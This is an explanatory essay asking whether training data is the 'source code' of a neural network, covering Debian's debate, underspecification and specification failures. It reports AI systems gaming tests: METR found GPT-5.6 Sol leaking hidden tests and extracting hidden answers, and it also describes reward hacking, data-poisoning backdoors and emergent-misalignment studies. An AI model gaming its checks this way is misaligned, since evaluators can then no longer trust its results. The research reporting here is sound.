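Free-software organisations have had to take a position on what counts as the source code of a trained network, because they promise people the source code of the software they distribute. Their usual test comes from the GNU General Public License, which, as All Things Open quotes it, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". The test prevents a company from handing over a binary and calling it the source. It is easy to apply to a chess engine, because a programmer who wants to change the value of a knight would much rather edit the rule than the machine code.

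Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system, requires source code for the programs in the main section of its archive. One of them is gnubg, a backgammon program that uses a neural network to play. Pappacoda notes that it has been in Debian since 2001, and that for more than 20 years nobody cared where its weights came from.

Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records an attempt to settle the matter by a vote of the project's developers. Mo Zhou proposed that Debian should keep a model out of the main section if its authors released it under a free licence but withheld the original training data or the training program. Discussion began on 21 April 2025, and eight developers seconded the proposal. In a 2024 exchange about the OSI's draft definition, Zhou had called freely licensed models with hidden training data "ToxicCandy".

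Other developers suggested different rules. Sam Hartman's option, which Aigars Mahinovs (2025) quotes in a reply, would sometimes have accepted a model without its original data, provided its own authors also changed it by training it further. In his own draft, Mahinovs proposed that the real source is "Training Data Information" and that the data itself is an intermediate build artifact, like the temporary files a compiler produces. In a *Counter-Proposal* (2025), Thorsten Glaser demanded the same freedom for models as for any other work in the archive, and said developers must honour the licences of everything they train on.

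Participants in the debate kept returning to fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a finished network on a smaller dataset. Mahinovs argued that a company adapting a language model to its own field starts from the finished weights, so the "binary" is the preferred form for modification. Russ Allbery (2025) replied that this is like using a software library without modifying it. Debian's developers rarely want to change libc, a basic library that most programs use, but they still ship its source code because sometimes somebody does.

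Mahinovs had also described a programming tool that saves its settings as a binary file. If a person arranges those settings through the tool's menus, the binary file seems to be the only source. Allbery agreed about this case, but said it was because a human had created the file directly, whereas an automated process creates a network's weights.

Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist and Debian developer, took a position between them. He thought that most changes to large models will start from the weights, but that the most general way to change a model requires the full dataset and training process. For example, a hospital could teach a language model its abbreviations by fine-tuning the weights on a few thousand of its reports. But to get a model that has never learned from a particular medical archive, it would need to remove the archive from the data and train again from scratch.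 The test is hard to apply to a model because the best form depends on the change, whereas source code is usually the best form for any change to an ordinary program.

In a later message, Allbery wrote that besides being modifiable, source code should let people audit a program and see how its authors constructed it, and that weights don't allow this. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a back door that makes the model respond in a special way to certain prompts. People who have the data can at least look for the back door. Zhou planned to build a small network with a back door and ask people who regarded the weights as the source to repair it by editing the matrices.

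An appendix to the proposal, which Debian published, explains that reproducing a model usually means training one that performs about as well, not one with identical weights. By contrast, Debian can often rebuild an ordinary program byte for byte. Zacchiroli tracked down both the training program and the data behind gnubg's weights, but he couldn't rerun the training. The first obstacle was that everything was written for an outdated version of Python.

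Debian never voted on the proposal. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), Zhou said that the community was "underprepared" and that someone first needed to find out which existing packages the rule would affect. Hartman dropped his alternative on 8 May, noting that it lacked enough seconds (*Withdrawing my option*, 2025). Glaser resubmitted his counter-proposal in February 2026. Debian's developers did vote on language models in August 2026, but about their use within the project.

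In 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release data that they can't legally share. The OSI rejects the idea that training data is source code, on the grounds that people don't program AI systems in the conventional sense and that the systems acquire their abilities during training.

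The Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition includes weights in the preferred form for modification, although weights are the output of training and a binary, the output of compilation, is not normally counted as part of a program's source. The OSI left some training data out partly because it wanted open-source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, where privacy rules prevent hospitals from sharing records. That may be a good reason for a licensing rule, but it doesn't change how much the records determine the network's behaviour.

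### The best candidate

The dataset is the closest match to source code. It supplies most of the information that ends up in the weights, and it accounts for the difference between a network that recognises dogs and one that reads X-rays. Even fine-tuning supports this choice. A hospital that fine-tunes a network collects new examples and runs gradient descent again from the old weights, rather than editing them by hand.

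Nothing like the C standard gives a dataset a meaning beyond its examples. A defender of the analogy could fill this gap by counting everything that goes into training as the source, including the architecture, the loss, the training code and the random starting values. If the hardware also does its arithmetic exactly the same way each time, these together determine the weights, and therefore how the network responds to every input.

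If the meaning of the source is defined as whatever training produces from it, training can never make a mistake. A network that misreads a stop sign as a speed limit sign would match its source perfectly. Its developers would still call this an error, but they would be judging it by their intentions, which the data and code may not state.

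## What gradient descent guarantees about the network it produces

Gradient descent guarantees only that a small enough step lowers the average loss on the training examples, whereas CompCert's theorem covers every input. The network's behavior on other inputs depends on which weights training reaches, and very different weights can have the same training loss.

### One step of training

Suppose the training sample contains *n* inputs, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, each paired with a desired output, *y*₁ to *yₙ*. Let *f*(*x*, *w*) be the network's output for the input *x* when its weights are *w*. If the loss is the squared error, the average loss over the sample is

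*L*(*w*) = [(*f*(*x*₁, *w*) − *y*₁)² + … + (*f*(*xₙ*, *w*) − *yₙ*)²] / *n*

and each step of gradient descent replaces *w* with

*w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*w*) lists the slope of the average loss with respect to each weight. The learning rate *η* is a small number that developers choose.

A network with two weights might estimate the price of a house, in units of £100,000, as *w*₁ times the number of bedrooms plus *w*₂ times the number of bathrooms. The sample has two houses. One has one bedroom and one bathroom and sold for 2 units, and the other has two of each and sold for 4. If both weights start at 0, the network estimates 0 for both houses, so the squared errors are 4 and 16 and the average loss is 10. The slope of the loss is −10 for each weight. With a learning rate of 0.05, both weights rise to 0.5, the estimates become 1 and 2, and the loss falls to 2.5. Further steps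 take both weights towards 1, where the loss is 0.

This calculation doesn't include a house with three bedrooms and one bathroom, so that house's true price doesn't affect any step. Training still changes the network's estimate for it, from 0 to 2 units after the first step and eventually to 4, because the estimate uses the weights that training adjusts. The update rule doesn't account for whether this brings the estimate closer to the true price.

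Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* explains why developers use the gradient. They could instead try random small changes to the weights and keep the best one, but with billions of weights this would take far too many trials. The gradient gives a useful direction for every weight at once. In practice, developers calculate it from a small batch of examples at each step rather than the whole sample, so the order of the examples also affects the final weights.

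### Ten switches and a lamp

An example with few enough inputs to count makes it easier to see how much the sample leaves open. Suppose ten on-off switches control a lamp, and developers want a network to predict whether the lamp is on. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. The true rule is that the lamp is on when at least six switches are on.

The developers train the network on 1,000 of the 1,024 inputs until it gets every one right. On each of the other 24, it could still answer yes or no. So 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 functions agree with the training data, and only one of them is the true rule. A programmer could write that rule in one line, and a correct compiler would preserve it for every input.

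If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would on average get 12 of the 24 missing inputs right, no better than tossing a coin. Networks usually do much better than that on new inputs of a familiar kind. Only 301 of the functions, about one in 56,000, get at least 22 of the missing inputs right. If networks regularly did that well, something besides the data would have to be favouring some functions over others.

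Real training sets cover a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, so a million training images would leave out almost all of them.

### What picks one function

The architecture rules out some functions before training starts. In the lamp example, developers could design the network to receive only the number of switches that are on. There are 11 possible numbers, so the network could compute at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 functions, and if all 11 numbers occur in the sample, only one of these functions fits. The sample then determines the output for every input, because the developers have assumed that it doesn't matter which switches are on. If they were wrong and only the third switch mattered, no choice of weights would fit the sample.

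Developers rarely know anything this definite about photographs or language, so they use architectures that can compute a very wide range of functions. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on correctly labelled pictures, and it did well on new ones. They then trained the same network on pictures with random labels. It learned almost all of these labels too, although they contained no pattern that could help it with new pictures. The architecture could therefore compute functions that fail on new pictures as well as functions that work on them.

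Starting weights can also determine the result. In the house example, suppose the weights start at 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 0. The network again estimates 0 for both houses in the sample, so the slopes are again −10, and each step raises both weights by the same amount. The difference between them stays at 2, and training ends with weights of 2 and 0. The loss is zero, as it was with weights of 1 and 1. But the network's estimate for the house with three bedrooms and one bathroom is now £600,000 instead of £400,000. The sample gives no reason to prefer either estimate, because every house in it has as many bathrooms as bedrooms.

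Changing the optimiser, the exact rule for updating the weights, can remove this dependence on the starting point. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Of all the pairs of weights that fit the two houses, 1 and 1 have the smallest sum of squares, so with mild weight decay both starting points lead to weights close to these. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because the weights 2 and 0 were right if bathrooms add nothing to the price of a house.

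Gradient descent also seems biased towards simple functions, even when developers don't explicitly encourage them. Researchers disagree about how strong this bias is and where it comes from.

### Training as a search for simple programs

Furman proposes that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. He says many researchers at leading AI companies already believe something like this but rarely write it down. If he is right, the function that training produces is far from arbitrary.

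His clearest example is a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 30 give 17. The researchers trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did no better than chance on the rest, presumably because it had only memorised the answers. They kept training it, and much later, over a few thousand steps, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from chance to nearly perfect.

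Other researchers then worked out how the network did this. It places each number at an angle on a circle, so that 113 equal steps make a full turn. It adds the two angles by combining their sines and cosines. Because angles wrap round after a full turn, the sum gives the remainder. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum, which is largest when *c* is correct. On one circle, 16 and 18 would score almost as highly as the correct answer, 17. The network therefore uses several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds, so that low scores on some circles cancel a wrong answer's high score on another.

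The memorised answers and the trigonometric algorithm fit the training data equally well, so the training loss can't explain why the network switched. Furman attributes the switch to weight decay, but notes that nobody knows how far this explanation extends to other networks. He also points to an image classifier from 2014 to 2015 in which researchers traced how a car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies.

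He acknowledges that researchers have found such clean algorithms in only a few networks, most of them small or unusually constrained. There is also no agreed definition of when a network has learned a particular program. Someone could gradually change the weights of a network that runs one algorithm into those of a network that runs another, with no clear point where one program ended and the other began. Nobody can explain how gradient descent, which relies only on the effects of small changes to the current weights, could search the enormous space of programs efficiently.

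A commenter on the essay argued that Furman should talk about simple functions rather than simple programs, because a complete table of sums and the trigonometric algorithm give the same answers and so generalise equally well. Furman replied that gradient descent works on one particular implementation, and that two networks computing the same function can change differently under further training.

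Another commenter raised a more damaging objection, that gradient descent can't find some very short programs. For example, given *n* switches, one line of code can report whether an odd number of *k* particular switches are on. But the computation a simple network needs to learn this from examples grows roughly as *n* to the power *k*. With 100 switches, that is about a million when *k* is 3 and 10²⁰ when *k* is 10. Furman agreed and gave another example, the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography. These have short programs, but their output looks random to anyone without the key, and a training method that could learn them quickly would break the encryption.

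The commenter who preferred to talk about functions noted that architecture and training on altered copies of the data, such as mirrored photographs, still affect how well networks generalise. This would be surprising if a general preference for simplicity fully explained generalisation. How simple a program is also depends on the language it is written in, and a third commenter said that attempts to avoid this dependence had proved very difficult.

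These objections are compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which gradient descent tends to find fairly simple programs that it can reach in small steps. This would explain why networks so often do well on new data. But it is much weaker than a compiler's guarantee, because the simplest program that fits the examples may not be the one the developers wanted. In the lamp example, the developers might happen to collect only inputs in which the first switch is on exactly when six or more switches are on. The rule "the first switch is on" would then fit the data and be simpler than the true rule.

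### The statistical guarantee

Developers can check a network without knowing why training produced it, by testing it on data they set aside before training. Suppose it makes no errors on 10,000 of these inputs, drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs it will receive in use. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 0.05 at *p* ≈ 0.0003.

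The developers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 0.03%, because a network with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 errors.

A test on held-out data is the closest thing to a compiler's correctness theorem that ordinary training can offer. It works for any architecture and training method, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe such a test as a contract about the network's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution.

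But a low average error rate doesn't guarantee that the network will handle any particular input correctly. If the network always fails on an input that turns up once in every 100,000 uses, that input has about a 90% chance of not appearing among the 10,000 test inputs. Someone who discovers it can enter it as often as they like. Thompson's altered login program would almost certainly have passed a test with 10,000 random passwords, because they were very unlikely to include the one he had chosen. By contrast, a proof that a binary follows its source leaves no exceptions for an attacker to find.

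The bound also improves slowly. To bring it down to one error in a million uses, developers would need about three million tests without an error. They also have to use a fresh set of tests for the network they finally choose. If they tried 100 networks, each with a true error rate of 0.03%, about five would get a perfect score by luck.

The bound no longer applies under distribution shift. For example, a network might fail only on photographs taken in heavy snow, which might make up 0.03% of the test distribution. If 30% of a customer's photographs in northern Norway show heavy snow, the network's error rate there could be 30%, even though the test soundly measured its performance on the original mix of inputs.

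The house example shows how several networks can pass the same test and later give different estimates. If every house in a town has as many bathrooms as bedrooms, and the price is always £200,000 per bedroom, the weights 1 and 1 and the weights 2 and 0 both give perfect estimates for 10,000 houses from that town. More tests there would not distinguish them. Their estimates would first differ when someone used them in another town, on a house with unequal numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

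### Experiments in which the same data gave different networks

The same thing happens with real language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final part that chose the answer.

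On a standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the same words appear in both will answer that it does. On questions like this one, the networks scored between 0% and 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

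The networks' standard test scores gave little indication of which ones could tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues thought the likely cause was that many different sets of weights had equally low loss and that BERT's architecture did little to favour any of them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that the networks that used grammar and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss, which are roughly valleys where gradient descent settled.

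D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification. They define a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases in which the network that scores best on such data doesn't work as intended. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did help to predict the diagnosis in that data, so even the network with the best possible held-out score would have used them. With underspecification, a network that works as intended also gets a top score, but training may return a different one.

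To find out whether this happened in practice, D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks while changing only choices that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. They then ran stress tests, each of which checks a particular requirement. One kind compares results for different groups of people, another uses data collected in a different way, and another makes a small change to an input and checks how the output responds. If the data had simply favoured the wrong answer, all of the retrained networks should have failed in much the same way. Instead, their results varied, in applications ranging from medical imaging to predictions from patients' health records. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a network behaves as intended in training but competently pursues a different goal elsewhere.

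Networks with different weights can give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms in networks that had learned to add two numbers and take the remainder. The "clock" adds angles on a circle, as in Furman's example. The "pizza" takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The direction from the centre to that midpoint gives half the sum of the two angles, or half the sum plus half a turn, and doubling either gives the right total. Small changes to the settings or the starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, but both algorithms give correct sums.

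### Variation between runs in 2025 and 2026

BERT is tiny by current standards. Researchers have since repeated this kind of experiment on the first stage of a language model's training, but few can afford to train a large model many times, so most of the evidence still comes from small ones.

In some experiments, changing the random seed usually made little difference. *PolyPythias* (2025) released 45 new training runs of language models with between 14 million and 410 million weights, using nine new seeds for each of five sizes. Training mostly followed the same course across seeds, although a few runs were outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model three times with different seeds, and the average scores over a range of tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

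Some differences are larger than that average. The researchers tested whether training a model on artificial sequences before ordinary text would help it. On average it helped by nearly two points with every seed. But on a test of grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9 depending on the seed, so a team that trained with only one seed could have concluded either that it helped or that it hurt.

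The results of fine-tuning can vary more. According to *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), language models fine-tuned with five seeds differed considerably in performance on several standard tasks. On COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points (a variance of 12.83).

Some variation of this kind comes from the test rather than the networks. A short test may contain questions that suit one network, even if both would do equally well on a longer one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separated the two effects by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimates that the standard deviation of its true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08,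 so nearly all of its variation came from differences between the networks.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models saw only a code for each city, never its coordinates, so they had to infer where the cities were from the statements. All 278 models used the same architecture and data and differed only in their random seed. Their final losses were within 5% of each other.

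Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups. Accuracy on this test ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. The loss did little to identify these 15, since only two of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about as many as a random selection of 27 would contain. Most models did well on new questions with all four cities from one group, whether or not they could handle the mixed ones.

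To find the cause, the researchers trained two of the worst models to imitate one of the best. Training them to copy its outputs on the original text made their outputs more similar to its own, but they got no better at the mixed questions after fine-tuning. Training them to copy its internal representation of the cities raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. This supports Furman's reply to his commenter, since the models' outputs were too similar to reveal how differently they would respond to further training.

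The setup was artificial, and even the best models got half of the mixed questions wrong. But Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with two ordinary language models. In the smaller one, with 160 million weights, copying the internal representation from a good run to a poor one raised accuracy on two-step reasoning questions from 25.6% to 40.3%. They tested no model with more than 410 million weights.

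### Three replies

A defender of the analogy might expect this variation to disappear as models grow. Furman argues that networks with different starting weights, and even different architectures, often develop similar internal representations. He takes this as a sign that they are finding the same good solutions, and writes that the final solution "is not a sensitive accident of the random seed". Yang and Park's results are a counterexample to this claim, at least for small models.

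Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured convergence directly in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They used models from the same family as *PolyPythias*, with five seeds for each size, and compared their next-word probabilities. Early in training, the models became more alike because they were all learning how common each word is. They then diverged as they started to use context, even though they were all getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended up about as different from each other as they had been at the start.

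This supports the defender's reply, but the similarity was uneven. Models agreed well on common words and on words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they ended training further apart than they began. Unusual inputs matter most for the analogy, since a held-out test already gives good evidence about common ones. The largest models in the study had 410 million weights, so the study can't show whether much larger ones agree on rare cases too. Size doesn't always reduce variation, since the larger version of BERT varied more between fine-tuning runs than the smaller one.

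If much larger models did agree on practically every input, the data and the architecture together would determine what the network does, as source code does for a binary, and the random seed would affect only how it does it. People would still need a way to find out what the data had determined. Networks can also agree on a wrong answer. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, all 100 networks gave the wrong answer to the same 526 questions in the standard test, though the answer marked as correct was arguably wrong for some of them.

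Developers can make training repeatable by fixing the seed and every other detail, but repeatability doesn't make training like compilation. A program that scrambles source code with a fixed cipher is repeatable too, and it isn't a compiler. Repeating the training exactly also doesn't settle how the network should treat new inputs. For the house with three bedrooms and one bathroom, a developer who always starts the house network at 1 and −1 will always get an estimate of £600,000, while one who always starts it at 0 and 0 will always get £400,000. The sample gives no reason to choose between these estimates.

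Compilers can also produce different binaries from the same source, as the defender can point out. One binary might multiply by 2 where another uses a left shift, but both have to give the result that the source defines. The clock and pizza algorithms similarly compute the same sums in different ways. But the networks that McCoy and colleagues trained gave different answers to the same question, and their training data didn't determine which answer was right.

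The defender could fairly compare inputs outside the sample to undefined behaviour in C, but the comparison doesn't help the defender much. C programmers can avoid undefined operations and still write useful programs, whereas developers train networks so that they can use them on inputs outside the sample. If all those inputs counted as undefined, 24 of the lamp network's 1,024 inputs would be undefined, and so would almost every input to an image classifier.

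## Training failures as faulty sources or faulty translations

When a correct compiler translates the invoice program with the mistyped tax rate, customers pay the wrong tax and people blame the programmer. Developers can try to sort the failures of trained networks in the same way: either they chose the wrong objective or data and the network learned it faithfully, or they chose the right ones and the network learned something else. Some failures clearly fit one description, but others fit both or neither, because people disagree about what the source is or because nothing in it covers the input on which the network failed.

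### What people want, what they write and what the system does

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote the first post on a new safety research blog at the AI company DeepMind. The post divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, according to *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). *AI and safety* (Alexander, 2018), a message to a mailing list on system safety, credits the blog with distinguishing the "ideal" specification (what people want a system to do) from the "revealed" specification (what it actually does). Alexander adds that the two can differ in any software, and that machine learning only provides new ways for this to happen.

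*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) puts a third level between these two and illustrates it with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is that the robot moves the mug to the right place within a certain time, without breaking it or anything else. The design specification is the objective the developers write, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. A robot might break the mug by dropping it onto the right spot and still score well on this formula.

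For ordinary software, the three levels are what the customer wanted, the source code, and the behaviour of the binary. The source is at fault if it differs from what the customer wanted, and the translation is at fault if the binary doesn't do what the source specifies. Rudner and Toner wrote that no widely applicable test or theory could ensure that a machine learning system does what its designers want. No compiler can ensure this for ordinary software either.

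Showing that training mistranslated an objective requires an objective that applies to the input where the network failed. The reward program for sorted lists always applies to that input, but a dataset of sorted lists usually doesn't.

### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. If the developers of the sorting network forget to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, the network could earn full reward by always returning an empty list. It would have learned exactly what the developers rewarded, and they could fix this by adding the missing check and training again.

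Rudner and Toner describe similar cases from real experiments. In a boat-racing video game, a network learned to earn the most points by driving its boat in endless circles in a harbour and repeatedly setting it on fire, without finishing the race. A tic-tac-toe program evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software.

They also describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' CVs. Amazon trained it on the CVs of people it had hired, so its objective was to rate similar applicants highly, whereas Amazon presumably wanted to find strong ones. The tool gave lower ratings to CVs containing words such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It had reproduced a pattern in Amazon's hiring, and the engineers discovered this only after several months.

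The compiler analogy works well for these failures because in each case the developers could blame something they had written or chosen. But the result of a faulty objective is harder to predict than the result of a faulty line of code. Anyone who reads the tax rate in the invoice program can work out the incorrect tax it will charge. Someone who reads the scoring rules for the boat race would have to think of the harbour loop on their own, because the rules contain no instruction to go there.

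A recent evaluation shows how much can depend on the difference between a literal objective and an intended one. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

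METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

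METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

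In the highest figure, passing the literal test counts as success, whether or not the model solved the task as METR intended. METR had written some of its other requirements into the task instructions, but the scoring program didn't enforce them. So the task had two written specifications, the instructions and the scoring program, and the model could satisfy the second while breaking the first.

An engineer who suspects a compiler bug can compare the binary with the source, but METR tested the finished model, and that alone can't show whether its tendency to cheat came from a faulty source or a faulty translation. If OpenAI had trained the model on tasks where exploits like these earned full reward, the model would have learned what OpenAI rewarded. If no exploit had earned reward, the habit would have to have come from somewhere else. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact task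 wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Its creators built it to test how well game-playing networks handle new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the character starts at the far left, the coin is at the far right, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin.

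In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on many such levels. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, and it learned to do so reliably. When they moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level, the network still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

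The agent did sometimes collect the coin on the way. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained network got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. The small difference could mean only that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the network was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the network reached it, the network passed through and kept going. Their training method also produces a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest when the character was at the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. So although the researchers rewarded only reaching the coin, the same training run produced two different substitutes for it,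 moving right in the network's behavior and being at the wall in the critic's estimates.

If the reward is the source code, this was a faulty translation. The reward gives 10 points for the coin wherever it is, so it was still correct in the new levels, where the network scored badly. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by score. A network that games its specification scores well on the written reward, while one with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on it in the new situation. DeepMind (2022) also stresses that goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the specification is correct.

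A defender of the analogy can reply that the source also includes the training levels. The coin was at the right-hand end of all of them, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers could remove this underspecification by editing the levels. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the network then found coins anywhere in the level.

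This is good evidence that developers can sometimes debug a network through its data, but how much they need to edit the data isn't obvious in advance. Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the network kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often somewhere else.

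The defender's reply also makes the verdict depend on what counts as the source. If the source is the reward alone, the translation was wrong, but if it also includes the levels, the source was ambiguous and training produced a network that fits one of its meanings. Programmers don't have this choice in C, because the standard defines what counts as the source.

Another of the maze experiments fits neither verdict. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem (89% of the time in a set of 102 trials). Choosing the gem was an error only if the developers wanted lines rather than yellow things. Nothing in training distinguished the two, so people can call the choice a failure only by appealing to what the developers had in mind.

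Language models can also learn more from their training than developers intended. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions about music, art and literature, with answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on popular tastes had no such effect. As in CoinRun, the model followed its examples in familiar situations and did something unwanted elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that the model was pursuing a particular goal, however.

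### Insecure code and unrelated answers

This experiment followed a 2025 discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues, who called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models on requests for code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic or malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a version of the Chinese model Qwen built for programming.

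Betley and colleagues used two control datasets, one with secure code and one with insecure code explicitly requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect. The second control matters most for the analogy because it shows that the effect depends on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code as well as on the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the finding and extended it beyond code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it with 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted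 illegal or unethical acts.

Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct ones did. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly incorrect answers had a slightly greater effect on average than obviously incorrect ones. The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned in many of the fields tested when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for incorrect answers, without showing it any examples to copy.

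The effect appears in models from more than one company. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models and two Qwen models on Betley's insecure code. It asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and all four models' answers became less aligned.

A careful reader of the insecure code could have predicted that the model would write more of it, but the advice to rob a bank would have been much harder to predict. OpenAI's researchers found the effect surprising because people would describe the training task as "producing insecure code" and the result as something like "being generally evil". They looked for the connection using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers strengthened features associated with misaligned characters, and one for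 a "toxic persona" had the largest influence. Suppressing this feature in misaligned models reduced their malicious answers, and strengthening it in the original model produced such answers.

This gives researchers a plausible explanation they can use in later cases. During the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and then training it on bad advice makes it more likely to behave like a character who would give that advice. Someone who knows this might now be suspicious of a dataset of bad advice, but it's still difficult to tell which datasets will have this effect.

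Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text associated with the relevant features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers derived from the same content did. A reader looking for dangerous ideas would presumably have flagged both the documents and the questions and answers.

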